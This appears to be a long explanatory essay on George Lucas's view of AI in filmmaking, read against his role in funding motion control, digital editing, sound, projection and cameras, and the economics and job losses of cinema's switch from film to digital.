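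Among those who opposed AI, Rian Johnson was the bluntest. The director of *The Last Jedi* told The Hollywood Reporter in late 2025 that AI was "making everything worse in every single way". Robots Over Dinosaurs' _‘F*** AI’_ quotes that remark and the shorter version in its title. Kathleen Kennedy, who ran Lucasfilm after Lucas, made a narrower objection in March 2026. Debroy's *Ex LucasFilms Head Kathleen Kennedy Echoes a Resounding “No” for Replacing Humans* reports that she opposed replacing people with AI, which leaves room for other uses.

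Mark Hamill, who played Luke Skywalker, was more uneasy than opposed. Disney had just announced a three-year, $1 billion deal that would let users of OpenAI's Sora make videos with more than 200 of its characters, including some from *Star Wars*. The deal reportedly excluded performers' voices and likenesses, but Bleeding Cool's *Mark Hamill "Apprehensive" About Disney/OpenAI AI Deal, Has Questions* reported that he still worried about the future of acting and about actors living on digitally.

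Nolan has criticised AI but does not reject it entirely. Dunn's article has a heading that says he "Completely Rejects AI in the Movies", and he did call AI a Trojan horse made of glass, in which everybody can see the Greeks. But he also told AFP that he expected it to produce useful "imaging tools" for filmmakers, and he dismissed as "a nonsense" the idea of it replacing human creativity wholesale. Tilly (2026), in *Christopher Nolan calls current AI protections “not enough” for directors*, reported in February that he wanted directors to have "a voice in how this tool is used moving forward", which implies he accepts that people will use it. Lucas accepts this too, but Nolan, unlike Lucas, thinks something can be done about it.

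### Is Lucas resigned or enthusiastic?

Reporters disagreed about whether Lucas was endorsing AI. TechSpot called him "so pro-AI", and SuperHeroHype said in its headline that he "strongly endorses" AI in filmmaking. Film Stories found his view depressing but said he wasn't endorsing the technology "so much as echoing a common sentiment" that people will have to deal with it. If Film Stories is right, his position is similar to Moore's.

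Good evidence supports the Film Stories reading. Lucas raised his hands as he said there was nothing you could do. The man in his horse and buggy speech lists real harms, and Lucas doesn't dispute any of them. Lucas never says a film made with AI would be better than one made without it, and he doesn't urge anyone to try it. Moore, who sounds more reluctant, at least advises people to find ways of working with AI.

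Lucas sounds more enthusiastic than resigned. He begins by saying that AI makes it "much easier for us to make movies", which is praise from someone who spent his career trying to make films easier to make. When Hazel raised the dangers, Lucas answered that AI could help to deal with them. Hazel also writes that the subject "immediately animates" him. "That's progress" is more ambiguous, since people say it with resignation as often as with pride, but Lucas has supported new equipment for decades and gives no sign here of regretting it.

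Film Stories is right that Lucas stops short of recommending AI, but he sounds much happier about it than Moore does. Of the filmmakers here, he is closest to Miller, who also thinks AI is here to stay and is glad of it. The comparison needs some care because Lucas probably spoke in 2024, while the others were reacting to the tools and arguments of the next two years.

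## How did Lucas help move filmmaking from film to computers?

Lucas answered Brut's question about AI with the history of digital effects, so the weight his answer deserves depends a good deal on his part in that history. "I didn't want to run equipment companies," he told A Rabbit's Foot. "I just wanted the equipment." He hired people who could build it, paid for much of the work and used the results on films that the whole industry watched. He is not an engineer and didn't design any of the machines himself.

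Most accounts of this work come from Lucasfilm or from people who worked there, and some of them disagree about who deserves the credit.

### A camera that could repeat a move

For *Star Wars*, Lucas wanted several spaceships at a time to fly like the fighter planes in Second World War footage, with the camera moving alongside them. ILM used models and had to film each one separately. Lucasfilm explains that one shot might need a ship, the surface of the Death Star, a field of stars and some laser fire, each on its own piece of film. Effects crews had traditionally kept the camera still so that these layers would line up. If the camera pans while filming the ship, it has to pan exactly the same way while filming the stars, or the ship will seem to slide.

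ILM built the Dykstraflex, a motion control camera that its crew named after their supervisor, John Dykstra. Dykstra (1977) describes the camera in *Star Wars*, an article for American Cinematographer. Motors that turned in small, precise steps moved it in seven ways, including along a track, up and down on a boom, and around its own axis. An operator looked through the lens and steered with a joystick while the electronics recorded each motor's position, frame by frame. If only the tilt was wrong, the operator recorded the tilt again while the machine played back the other movements.

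The crew could then play the move back much more slowly. In one of Dykstra's examples, the camera had to travel 40 feet and stop in under six seconds, which was dangerous and too fast for the motors. So the crew programmed the move at half speed and shot it at one frame a second. Six seconds of film is 144 frames, so the shot took almost two and a half minutes, and the camera averaged about three inches a second instead of nearly seven feet.

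The slow speed also made the models look bigger. With a full second of exposure, the crew could use a smaller lens opening, which keeps both near and distant parts of a model in focus. Because the camera kept moving while the shutter was open, the ship blurred slightly, as a real aircraft would. Stop-motion animation often looks jerky because the model stands still for each frame and doesn't blur.

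ILM still had to combine the layers. The crew filmed each ship against a glowing blue screen and used the blue to make mattes, strips of film that are black in some areas and clear in others. One matte kept light off the part of the new negative where the ship would go while the crew printed the stars around it. Another covered the stars while they printed the ship into the gap. For a shot of one fighter chasing another over the Death Star, Dykstra counted 28 pieces of film that had to go through the printer, not counting the original negatives and some of the mattes. The film's roughly 365 effects shots needed 3,838 elements, more than ten per shot.

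The electronics moved the camera, but the picture stayed on film from beginning to end. Larry Cuba, an outside artist, made the movie's best-known computer graphics, the plan of the Death Star in the pilots' briefing.

Repeating cameras weren't new, either. *VFX Firsts* (2021), from befores & afters, traces them back to 1914, when James Brautigam, a camera operator for Thomas Edison, built a mechanical one for double exposures. VFX Voice's *Pivotal Technology* (2026) describes closer precedents. Douglas Trumbull's team had made repeatable camera moves past the models in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Dykstra had worked at a laboratory in Berkeley where a computer steered a small camera around a model suburb. However, the earlier film rigs couldn't speed up or slow down during a move, as a dogfight constantly requires.

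Dykstra says he and the electronics designer Al Miller already had a basic design when Lucas gave them a use for it. In 1978, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences honoured Dykstra, Miller and Jerry Jeffress for the work. Dykstra also credits Don Trumbull, Richard Alexander and Bill Shourt with the mechanical side, and Richard Edlund, who photographed the models, with helping to design equipment he would use.

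Lucas set the problem and helped supply a precise guide, a battle sequence cut together from old war movies. ILM took the size, speed and position of its ships from that sequence. Lucas now tells people to accept new technology, but he was nervous about it then and needed some persuading. Dykstra told the film memorabilia dealer Prop Store that Lucas grew frustrated because the crew had to build the cameras before it could prove that the models would work. Dykstra was sure that Lucas would often have preferred physical effects.

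### The computer division and Pixar

After *Star Wars*, Lucas had the money to try computers on other parts of filmmaking. In 1979 he recruited Ed Catmull, a computer scientist at the New York Institute of Technology, to start a computer group at Lucasfilm. Alvy Ray Smith, who ran the graphics research, writes in *Curriculum Vitæ* that the group came to cover graphics, video editing, digital audio and games.

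Lucas wanted tools from Catmull and Smith, who wanted to make a movie. *Pixar History Revisited*, on Smith's website, says their group formed in about 1975 to make the first completely digital film. It calls Lucas the second of the group's three wealthy patrons, after Alexander Schure, who founded the New York institute, and before Steve Jobs. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A With Alvy Ray Smith, Cofounder of Pixar*, Smith says Lucas didn't at first see the potential of computer graphics and "thought we were just a bunch of nerds". Smith isn't a neutral witness, since he has spent years correcting stories that give Pixar's patrons too much credit. His accounts also differ on who made first contact. In the interview he says Lucas telephoned the group, but his CV says he and Catmull made the first approach.

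One of the group's most useful contributions was a better way of doing what ILM had done with mattes. A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with numbers for its red, green and blue. Smith had already helped to devise the alpha channel, a fourth number that records how much of the pixel an object covers, and fxguide's *Alvy Ray Smith* connects it with the birth of digital compositing. If *F* is the colour of the object, *B* the colour of the background and *α* the fraction covered, the combined colour is

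*C* = *αF* + (1 − *α*)*B*

Suppose the edge of a black spaceship covers half of a pixel, with a white planet behind it. Then *α* is 0.5 and the pixel comes out mid-grey, which makes the edge look smooth. This one number replaces both mattes. In optical printing, each new copy of the film loses some quality, but a computer can combine any number of layers without copying film.

The group got its first big chance to show what it could do when another studio, Paramount, asked ILM for help with *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982). Smith stayed up all night drawing storyboards for a computer-made sequence in which a device called Genesis turns a dead planet into a living one. Smith also directed the sequence, so Lucas's role was hiring the people and owning the company.

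James Moorer led the sound team that built SoundDroid. Recording, editing and mixing had needed separate machines, and every analogue copy of a tape added noise. SoundDroid stored sound as numbers on magnetic disks, so a computer could rearrange and copy it without loss. The SMPTE Journal paper *SoundDroid* says the machine could also add reverberation, change pitch and imitate the Doppler shift of a passing vehicle. Fortune's *Droids for Sale* (1985) put its price at $175,000 and reported that the company saw 800 possible customers. Lucas could have used one for his own films, since *Return of the Jedi* had about 130 separate soundtracks.

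In February 1986 the graphics group left to become Pixar. According to *Pixar Myth No. 1*, also on Smith's website, Jobs put $10 million into the new company, which paid Lucasfilm $5 million for rights to the technology and kept the other $5 million to run itself. Lucasfilm could go on using the technology. Jobs received 70% of the shares and the employees 30%. The deal is usually described as Jobs buying Pixar from Lucas for $10 million.

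Lucas paid for the group that became Pixar at a time when few others would have, and sold it nine years before it released *Toy Story*. Festival de Cannes' *George Lucas Honorary Palme d'or*, which announced his award in 2024, overstates his role by saying he "founded the famous animation studio Pixar".

The Los Angeles Times' *Lucas Film Innovations Spawn Varied Ventures* called the sale "arguably one of the worst deals in movie history". In hindsight it was, but Pixar was a poor business at first. It sold a graphics computer, priced at about $105,000 when Fortune described it, but too few people bought it. Pixar later sold the product to another company for $2 million, according to Ohio State University. Jobs had to put about $50 million into Pixar by 1991, money Lucas would have had to find himself if he had kept the company. Smith says he and Catmull wanted to leave partly because they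 feared that Lucas could no longer afford them after his divorce.

### Editing without cutting film

Film editors in the 1970s physically cut a copy of the film and taped the pieces together. They hung unused pieces in a bin, and an assistant searched through it if the director wanted a different take. To reach a shot in the middle of a reel, someone had to wind through everything before it. Lucas called this a "19th century process", according to Lucasfilm.

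EditDroid, which Ralph Guggenheim helped to oversee, let an editor work on copies of the footage. Technicians transferred the film to videotape and then to laserdiscs, which held about 30 minutes each. A laserdisc player can jump straight to a numbered frame. The editor chose where each shot began and ended, the computer stored those choices as a list, and the players showed the shots in that order. The editor could change a cut by changing the list. A laboratory cut the original negative to match only after the editor had finished.

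A player took time to jump to a new shot, so the system needed several. While one showed a shot, another could find the next. *Digital Offline Video Editing* (Robley, 1993) describes a later version with six to ten players and two identical sets of discs, which let an editor dissolve between two shots from the same disc. If there weren't enough players for a complicated sequence, the editor had to record part of it on tape before watching the whole sequence.

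The discs were expensive too. Fortune reported that Lucas and his editors had cut *Return of the Jedi* from 90 hours of footage, and that EditDroid would have saved at least a third of the editing time. Ninety hours would have filled 180 discs, or 360 with the duplicates. At $90 a disc, the price Robley reported ten years later, the 360 discs would have cost $32,400 before editing began.

CBS and Memorex introduced a computer system that could jump between shots, the CMX 600, in 1971. EditDroid's contribution was to make such a system feel familiar to film editors. Its operations manager told Robley that it was the first with a pictorial timeline, which is still how most editing software lays out a film. The Los Angeles Times was wrong to call EditDroid "the first digital-editing system", because the CMX 600 came earlier and the pictures on EditDroid's discs were analogue.

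Lucasfilm first showed its EditDroid editing machine publicly in 1984. *Fortune* reported a price of $93,000 and 300 potential customers. The company made about two dozen, although Shamir's *The Lost City of NLEs*, a newsletter article from an editing software company, puts the total at 30. The article quotes a colourist who said the machine "never worked very well" and that his firm refused to pay for it. An engineer who helped rebuild it said the later version was reliable.

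Lucasfilm demonstrated EditDroid with scenes from *Return of the Jedi*, but Lucas hadn't edited the film on it, which can't have helped sales. According to Lucasfilm, EditDroid had still seen only limited use in the early 1990s, when Lucas had his television series about the young Indiana Jones edited on it. By then a company called Avid was selling a system that kept footage on computer hard disks, so editors no longer had to wait for someone to press a laserdisc. Lucasfilm sold its editing technology to Avid in 1993.

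Lucas was right that editors would move to computers, but he chose the wrong kind of disc. Hardly anyone bought the product. Bob Doris, who helped run the computer division, gave the Los Angeles Times a flattering but fairly accurate description: "We were 10 years ahead of the commercial reality."

### From a stained-glass knight to dinosaurs

After Pixar split from Lucasfilm, ILM built up its own computer graphics team. Before the split, the Lucasfilm group had made a knight who steps out of a stained-glass window in *Young Sherlock Holmes* (1985). ILM followed with a creature made of seawater in *The Abyss* (1989) and the liquid-metal killer in *Terminator 2* (1991). Glass, water and metal suited the computers of the time because reflections were easier to calculate than skin.

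Living animals were harder to create with computers. For *Jurassic Park* (1993), Steven Spielberg planned to show many of the dinosaurs with go motion, a form of stop motion that the animator Phil Tippett had developed with ILM. Motors moved the puppet slightly during each exposure, adding some of the blur that ordinary stop motion lacked. ILM's animators Steve Williams and Mark Dippé then made computer tests of a walking *Tyrannosaurus* that persuaded Spielberg to use computer animation instead. Tippett stayed to supervise how the dinosaurs moved.

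To make a dinosaur, ILM's artists built its surface in the computer as a mesh of points and gave it a skeleton of joints. An animator posed the skeleton at important moments, called keyframes, and the computer filled in the positions between them. Other artists painted the skin and placed digital lights to match those on the set. The computer then calculated the colour of every pixel, which is called rendering. ILM also had to scan the live footage into a computer, reproduce the real camera's movement, combine the dinosaur with the footage and record the result onto film.

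Working with the Dykstraflex had prepared some of ILM's staff for this. Motion control moves and animated walks are both made up of curves that show how a position changes over time. Peter Daulton, who operated the camera in the 1980s and became a computer animator in 1993, told VFX Voice that learning to smooth those curves "was a step toward CG". Dennis Muren, who led the effects work on *Jurassic Park*, said he had used what he learned about designing shots from the Dykstraflex, though the film used no motion control.

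James Cameron directed *The Abyss* and *Terminator 2*, Spielberg directed *Jurassic Park*, and their studios paid for the effects. Lucas's important contribution was as an investor. He owned the company that produced the effects and had paid for years of research before there was much demand for it. Muren, Williams, Dippé and their colleagues made the images.

### Showing a film without film

By the late 1990s, editors and effects artists worked largely on computers, but most movies were still shot on film and nearly all were shown on film projectors. Film prints were copies of copies, and they picked up scratches and dirt with use. A digital projector could show the same quality of picture throughout a movie's run.

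Lucasfilm put digital versions of *The Phantom Menace* into four American cinemas on 18 June 1999, after the movie had opened on film. The American Society of Cinematographers' account dates this to 18 July, but Bend's *Electronic Cinema Debut* (1999) and Pettitt and Walker's *DLP Cinema™ Color Management* both say June. According to the ASC, two of the cinemas were around Los Angeles and two were in New Jersey. In each area, one cinema used a Texas Instruments projector and the other used a Hughes-JVC projector. The digital version played from high-definition tape or a disk server.

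The Texas Instruments projector contained chips covered with microscopic mirrors, one for each pixel. Each mirror tilted rapidly to send light either through the lens or away from it. A pixel looked brighter the more time its mirror spent sending light through the lens. In the Hughes-JVC projector, a liquid crystal layer controlled how much light reached the screen.

Audiences disagreed about digital projection. In The Christian Science Monitor's *At the movies, digital 'revolution' gets mixed reviews*, one woman said, "You couldn't pay me to watch a movie in digital again", while supporters praised the clear picture and strong colours. Some viewers who saw both projectors greatly preferred the one from Texas Instruments.

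Texas Instruments and Hughes-JVC had built the projectors, and Lucas promoted them by providing the most eagerly awaited film of the year. The Digital Bits' *History, Legacy & Showmanship* recalls that Miramax rushed out *An Ideal Husband* in a rival digital system on the same day, but far fewer people would have noticed how the cinema projected a comedy of manners from an Oscar Wilde play. Pettitt and Walker, who worked for Texas Instruments, report that later trials reached more than 45 cinemas and over four million people.

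### Shooting *Attack of the Clones*

Lucas had hoped to shoot *The Phantom Menace* digitally, but the cameras weren't ready. Lucasfilm used a digital camera only for some additional scenes in August 1998. That system recorded video at about 30 frames a second, each made of two interlaced halves, whereas film runs at 24 complete frames a second. Converting between the two formats can damage both movement and detail.

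Mike Blanchard, who managed much of the technical work, described the next step to Lucasfilm's historian, Seastrom (2022). Sony would build a camera that recorded 24 complete frames a second, Panavision would make the lenses, and Fred Meyers of ILM would make the cameras work with post-production. The ASC suggested that Meyers's job was perhaps the first important addition to the camera crew since the Technicolor consultant. The cameras arrived about a week before filming began in June 2000, and the four main ones had serial numbers 00001 to 00004.

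Recording the pictures was difficult because there were so many numbers. A high-definition frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or 2,073,600. Good colour needs about 10 bits each for red, green and blue, which makes 30 bits a pixel. At 24 frames a second, that comes to

1,920 × 1,080 × 30 × 24 = 1,492,992,000 bits a second

This is about 1.5 gigabits, or 187 megabytes, every second, and about 672 gigabytes an hour. The largest desktop hard drives of 2000 held less than 100 gigabytes, so each hour from each camera would have needed at least seven of them, and no single drive could write data that quickly. A portable video recorder had to record much less data.

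Sony's tape format, HDCAM, reduced the data in two stages, the first of which discarded some of it. HDCAM used 8 bits for each value instead of 10, which allows 256 levels of brightness instead of 1,024, and it stored fewer values for each line. According to a statement by Meyers preserved in the forum thread *Attack of the Clones 35mm* (yotsuya, 2020), the 1,920 pixels across the picture became 1,440 values for brightness and 960 for colour. If the 960 covers both of the format's colour channels, as HDCAM's usual specification implies, each line needed 2,400 values of 8 bits. That is 19,200 bits, a third of the original 57,600.

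The recorder then compressed the remaining data by roughly four to one. Neighbouring parts of a picture are usually alike, so software can describe a small block of pixels as a few broad patterns and store the finest detail less precisely. Viewers tend not to notice, partly because eyes are less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness.

HDCAM discarded much of the picture's colour detail. Effects artists notice this loss because their software separates an actor from a blue screen by looking for the edge between the blue and everything else. Lucas also cropped the picture to a shape 2.4 times as wide as it was high, which left 800 of the 1,080 lines, according to the audio magazine Mix. John Knoll of ILM told Studio Daily's *Star Wars' John Knoll on Using the Force of Next-Gen High-Def* (2005) that strong colours in bright objects could break into bands instead of fading smoothly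 to white. For *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), Lucas used newer Sony equipment that recorded colour more fully.

Digital shooting also had practical advantages. Makeup artists could see problems on a large monitor and fix them immediately. Editors had the morning's footage later that day, whereas film might have taken several days, so Lucas could add a missing shot before the crew took down the set. The release prints also improved because ILM recorded the finished digital film straight onto new negatives, avoiding the two intermediate copies that laboratories normally made between the original negative and the print. Most cinemas still had film projectors, so ILM recorded each reel seven times, taking about 45 hours each time.

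Seastrom calls *Attack of the Clones* the first major blockbuster shot entirely on digital cameras, which is a safer claim than Digital Camera World's that it was the first such feature. Independent directors had already used cheap digital video, and the French fantasy film *Vidocq* (2001), which Pitof shot with the same model of Sony camera, came out earlier. Seastrom also recalls the producer Rick McCallum saying that there were no film cameras in reserve, but Mix reported that Panavision film cameras were standing by in Australia. If Mix is right, Lucas took a slightly smaller risk than McCallum's remark implies.

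Even so, Blanchard thinks it was a huge gamble. He said no studio head would have approved a $100 million film on an untested camera system, and that Lucas could do it because he owned the company. Blanchard is hardly impartial, but he is probably right. Sony and Panavision invented the equipment, and Lucas gave them a deadline and a film that made developing it worthwhile.

Many people disliked how Lucas used computers in the Star Wars prequels. Critics complained that the computer-made crowds, creatures and cities looked weightless, and that the actors seemed lost among things they couldn't see. The films did use a lot of computer imagery, including for every clone trooper, but they also used many physical models, and the computer effects weren't to blame for stiff line readings.

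Lucas's answer to A Rabbit's Foot, that these are children's films, doesn't address whether the effects look real. Knoll, who helped create them, has since partly supported the critics. He built a new motion control rig in his garage to film a model spaceship for the television series *The Mandalorian*. He used the model in only 16 shots, but he told VFX Voice that it had "a look" that was surprisingly hard to match with computer graphics, and ILM changed its digital version accordingly.

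### How much of this applies to AI?

Lucas's record makes him worth hearing on where film technology is going, but it doesn't make him a reliable forecaster. He was right that editing, sound, cameras and projection would go digital. But he was too early with EditDroid, was slow to see what computer graphics could do, and sold the division that became Pixar. This suggests he could be right about AI in general and still wrong about which tools will matter or when.

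Lucas's role in the switch to digital also doesn't fit well with the idea that there's nothing anyone can do. Blanchard told Seastrom that people now think of digital filmmaking as "a natural progression of technology but it really wasn't". According to Blanchard, it came when it did because Lucas, who was rich and stubborn, insisted on it against much of the industry. If one person can speed up a technology, people might also be able to slow it down or change its direction.

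A bigger difficulty is that most of the tools Lucas paid for carried out choices that somebody had made. In Dykstra's account of the fighter chase, his artists decided that the pursuing ship would fire seven lasers, the first on the twelfth frame and the second on the fourteenth, and that some would pass in front of the other ship and some behind. They also drew the light each laser would cast on the ships. Someone using a video generation model can ask for "a volley of lasers" and leave those details to the software.

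Defenders of AI can fairly reply that effects artists stopped deciding every detail long ago. For the wall of fire that spreads across the planet in the Genesis sequence of 1982, William Reeves wrote a program that launched thousands of particles, choosing their speeds and directions at random within limits he had set. Loren Carpenter used a similar idea to make mountains, starting with a rough shape and adding smaller and smaller random bumps. Artists later simulated smoke, cloth, crowds and, in *The Perfect Storm* (2000), the sea. In the 1990s Rob Bredow, now at ILM, helped turn a program for smoke and fire into one that controlled swarms of insects and fighter jets. Even animators who set the key poses by hand let the computer fill in most of the frames.

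Computers were already filling in what artists left out before generative AI. AI differs partly in degree, since it can also generate an actor's expression, which matters far more to an audience than the path of a spark. An artist running a simulation can also usually change the wind and leave everything else alone. That is harder with a written prompt, although newer AI tools give users more control by accepting sketches, reference images and existing footage.

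A more important difference between simulation and AI video is where the detail comes from. Reeves's sparks came from random numbers and rules he had written, and a simulated wave comes largely from equations for how water moves. A video generation model produces sparks and waves from patterns in footage that other people shot. That footage is often used without their permission or any payment, and the history of simulation doesn't settle whether this is fair.

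*Star Wars* borrowed from existing footage too, as Lucas's defenders could point out. In Dykstra's example, his crew took the movements of two wartime fighter planes, a Mustang and a Zero, from an old clip and gave them to two model spaceships. But ILM copied only the movements, photographed everything else itself, and knew which clip it was copying. Someone who asks an AI model for a dogfight usually can't find out whose footage shaped the result.

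## What happened when filmmakers resisted digital film?

Digital cinema replaced photographic film almost everywhere, as Lucas had expected, but it took much longer than he wanted. Most leading films still used film in 2011, nine years after *Attack of the Clones*, although Film Stories wrote that his early use of digital cameras led almost the whole industry away from celluloid "within just a few years". Cinema owners delayed buying digital projectors until someone helped pay for them, and a group of directors got the studios to keep the last big film factory in business.

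### How quickly did film disappear?

Lucas hoped to open *Attack of the Clones* on 2,000 digital screens in the United States but got 63, according to the film historian David Bordwell's *Pandora's Digital Box* (2012). Three years later, fewer than a hundred American screens could show *Revenge of the Sith* digitally, and Lucas complained that cinema owners were "still just arguing among themselves about nothing". John Fithian, who ran their trade association, replied that he didn't put projectors in just for Star Wars.

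The figures up to 2011 in the table below are Bordwell's. The later ones come from ETCentric's *Nearly 90 Percent of World's Cinema Screens are Now Digital* (2015), the MPAA's *2015 Theatrical Statistics Summary* (2016) and Forrester's *Digital now dominates cinema delivery* (2017).

| End of year | Digital screens worldwide | Share of all screens | United States or North America |
|---|---|---|---|
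| 2000 | 30 | 0.02% | – |
| 2005 | 848 | under 1% | about 330 |
| 2009 | about 16,000 | – | about 7,500 (19%) |
| 2010 | 36,103 | about 30% | over 16,000 |
| 2011 | – | just over half | about 26,000 (two-thirds) |
| 2014 | 127,688 | 89.8% | 96% |
| 2015 | about 141,000 | 93% | – |
| 2016 | over 155,000 | nearly all | – |

The early percentages are rough because Bordwell gives several totals for the world's screens, from about 124,000 to 164,000. The digital share in 2010 could have been as low as 22%. Even so, very few cinemas converted in the first nine years, and most of the rest did so in the next five.

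Directors switched to digital cameras over roughly the same period. In *Film vs digital*, Stephen Follows checked the 100 highest-grossing films in the United States each year. The first shot digitally came out in 2002, and digital didn't reach half of them until 2012. Among the top 200, digital had overtaken film by 2013. *List of films shot on digital video prior to 2012*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts its share of the top 200 at over 80% in 2014 and over 90% in 2016. In *The use of digital vs celluloid film on Hollywood movies*, Follows found that 91% used digital and 14% used film in 2018, with some productions using both.

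Taste partly affected how quickly filmmakers switched to digital. Science fiction directors switched early, while makers of war films and romances kept using film for longer. A cinematographer told Follows that people associate film's softness with the past, and that it makes actors look more attractive. Directors could choose between film and digital for each movie, whereas cinema owners who bought a projector had to keep using it for years.

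### Who paid for the projectors?

Digital projectors did not increase ticket sales by themselves, and Bordwell doubts that most moviegoers noticed the difference. The savings went to the distributors, which supply films to cinemas. The biggest distributors were the six major Hollywood studios.

The consultant Michael Karagosian (2017), in *Virtual Print Fee Basics*, puts a film print at about $1,500 and a digital copy at about $300. For a movie opening on 3,000 screens, the copies would cost

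On film: 3,000 × $1,500 = $4,500,000

On digital: 3,000 × $300 = $900,000

The distributor would save $3.6 million, or $1,200 a screen. The cinemas would save nothing on copies and would have to buy the digital projectors. Bordwell puts the price of each at $70,000 to $100,000, compared with $20,000 to $50,000 for a film projector that would run for many years. At $85,000 each, 3,000 digital projectors would cost $255 million.

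Karagosian estimates that across the United States, studios stood to save about $850 million a year and cinemas had to spend about $3 billion on equipment. The savings would cover that spending in about three and a half years, so the change made sense for the industry as a whole, but cinemas were having to pay for savings that went to the studios.

The solution was the virtual print fee, which Follows, in *When and how the film business went digital*, describes as a compromise. Each time a cinema booked a new film digitally, the distributor paid a fee towards the projector. The money often went to a middleman who had bought the equipment and lent it to the cinema, because direct payments from studios might have attracted the attention of antitrust lawyers. Bordwell puts the fee at about $800. In the example, the distributor would pass on $2.4 million of its savings and keep

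3,000 × ($1,200 − $800) = $1,200,000

For the owner of one screen, the time it took for fees to cover their share of the equipment's cost depended on how many new films the screen showed. American agreements typically let fees cover up to 80% of the cost, or $68,000 of an $85,000 system. At $800 a booking, that takes 85 bookings. A multiplex screen with 17 new films a year would reach that number in five years. A screen with eight would need more than ten years, and the fees typically stopped after ten. The agreements also counted interest and overheads, which would lengthen these times. Karagosian adds that digital projectors last about ten years and that nobody was offering fees for their replacements.

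### What did cinemas gain by waiting?

More than a dozen American cinema chains had filed for bankruptcy protection in the early 2000s, so they had little money to risk on new equipment. They also had reason to doubt that the equipment would stay current. The projectors Lucas wanted them to buy showed a picture about 1,300 pixels wide. In 2002 the major studios set up a joint company, Digital Cinema Initiatives, to agree on a standard, and its July 2005 specification required a width of about 2,000 pixels. A projector bought at Lucas's urging in 2002 would have fallen short of the standard three years later.

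Cinema owners had less success in negotiating control over screenings. The studios wanted encryption that would let a film play only on an approved projector, at approved times. In December 2003, Fithian and his European counterpart wrote to ask who would control the security equipment and when, if ever, it should prevent a screening. The two sides agreed on some practical matters, such as how easily a cinema could move a film between auditoriums, but Bordwell judges that the studios conceded relatively little.

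Fees alone didn't persuade most cinemas. In 2005 Lucas, James Cameron and other directors went to the cinema owners' convention in Las Vegas to promote 3D, which needed digital projectors. Lucas hoped to have a 3D version of the original *Star Wars* ready by 2007, which he said left the owners two years to prepare. He didn't start releasing the 3D versions until 2012, but other directors released 3D films sooner, and audiences were willing to pay $2 to $5 more for a 3D ticket. Cameron's *Avatar* came out in December 2009, and the number of digital screens more than doubled in the following year.

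By 2012 the excitement over 3D was fading. Sanford uses 3D as a counterexample to Lucas, because people once called it the next evolution of film and it has barely advanced since. Sanford has a point, but 3D also helped sell cinemas the digital projectors that did take over. Karagosian calls this use of 3D "last minute and lucky", which suggests that the switch to digital didn't have to happen when it did.

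Even then, the rest of the conversion might have been slow. *Digital Cinema Experiences Strong Growth in 2011*, from Karagosian's firm MKPE Consulting, predicted that American conversions would slow substantially once a little over half the screens had changed. Three years later 96% had, probably because distributors threatened to stop supplying film. Fithian warned owners in March 2011 that prints might be unavailable by the end of 2013, and that anyone who didn't get on "the digital train" soon was choosing to leave the business. Twentieth Century Fox then wrote to cinemas that it would stop sending prints by that date at the latest. Cinema owners could do very little about it at that point, but by then they had a subsidy and a better projector.

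### Who lost work?

Small cinemas did worst under these terms. Bordwell expected thousands of screens to close because their owners couldn't afford to convert. At the start of 2015, several thousand American screens still hadn't converted. On a projectionists' forum, Frese (2010) reported second-hand that discount and seasonal cinemas wouldn't qualify for the fees, because they rarely showed a film on its national release date. This fits a scheme that paid most for new films in wide release. It's hard to say how many cinemas closed for this reason, since small cinemas also close for many other reasons.

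Some governments subsidized the switch to digital projection. The UK Film Council helped pay for 250 digital screens, mostly in smaller, regional and independent cinemas. Norway converted all 420 of its commercial screens, partly with public money. A small cinema's chances therefore depended on its country as well as on the technology.

Cinemas already needed fewer projectionists in the 1970s, when a new system let one person run several screens. Digital projection reduced the need much further, because films arrived on hard drives and a manager could line up the whole programme on a monitor. In Madison, Wisconsin, the main chain converted to digital just before Labor Day 2011 and fired its projectionists.

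The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* counted 10,290 projectionists in the United States. The May 2011 edition counted 8,890 and the May 2023 edition 2,610, a fall of about 70% in twelve years. Cinema closures during the pandemic can't explain most of this loss, because Data USA's *Motion picture projectionists*, which uses a different survey, shows the workforce falling from 7,401 in 2014 to 3,235 in 2017. Projectionists' average pay more than doubled between 2004 and 2023, to $21.06 an hour, probably because the jobs that survived were more specialised.

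The number of laboratories that could handle movie film fell even faster, from 260 in 2011 to 111 in 2013, according to Celluloid Junkie's *Can Filmmakers Really Help Kodak Craft New Image* (2014). Kodak's sales of movie film fell 96%, from 12.4 billion feet in 2006 to 449 million in 2013. Kodak also laid off 47,000 people after 2003, but that figure covers the whole company, which was losing its ordinary camera business too.

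Most of the fall in film sales must have come from theaters switching to digital projection, because prints used far more film than cameras did. A 35mm projector runs through 90 feet a minute, so a two-hour movie takes 10,800 feet. Four thousand prints, an ordinary number for a blockbuster, would take 43 million feet, nearly a tenth of everything Kodak sold in 2013. Directors who kept shooting on film couldn't make up for the loss of those print sales.

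### Phil Tippett and the dinosaurs

Phil Tippett's stop-motion team lost its job on *Jurassic Park* but later found a way to rejoin the production. Tippett was in the room when Steven Spielberg saw ILM's computer-made *Tyrannosaurus* and decided to use it. By Tippett's own account in befores & afters' *The oral history of the Dinosaur Input Device* (2020), Spielberg asked how he felt, Tippett said, "I feel extinct," and Spielberg put the line in the movie. *Jurassic Park, Animation, and Scientific Visualization* repeats a different version, in which Tippett asks, "Don't you mean extinct?" after Spielberg tells him he is out of a job.

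The animator Randal Dutra had spent five months on the film when the news reached Tippett's studio in April 1992. His colleague Craig Hayes said their preparations for stop-motion "just evaporated literally overnight". Tippett caught pneumonia, spent two weeks in bed and thought it was all over.

But the production still needed people who knew how animals move. Many computer animators of the time had worked on flying logos and cartoonish commercials, while Tippett's team had studied dinosaurs and sketched animals in the wild. There was no time to teach them the software. Some of them had barely held a mouse, and Hayes remembers them watching their hands instead of the cursor.

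The Dinosaur Input Device got around this. It was a metal dinosaur skeleton, like the one inside a stop-motion puppet, with a sensor at each joint. An animator bent it into a pose by hand, and the computer copied the pose onto a digital dinosaur. The largest version had 74 sensors and 296 wires. The motors that moved the device put electrical noise into the wires, and its spine didn't bend in the same places as the digital dinosaur's. But Tippett's studio used it for the shot in which the *Tyrannosaurus* breaks out of its enclosure.

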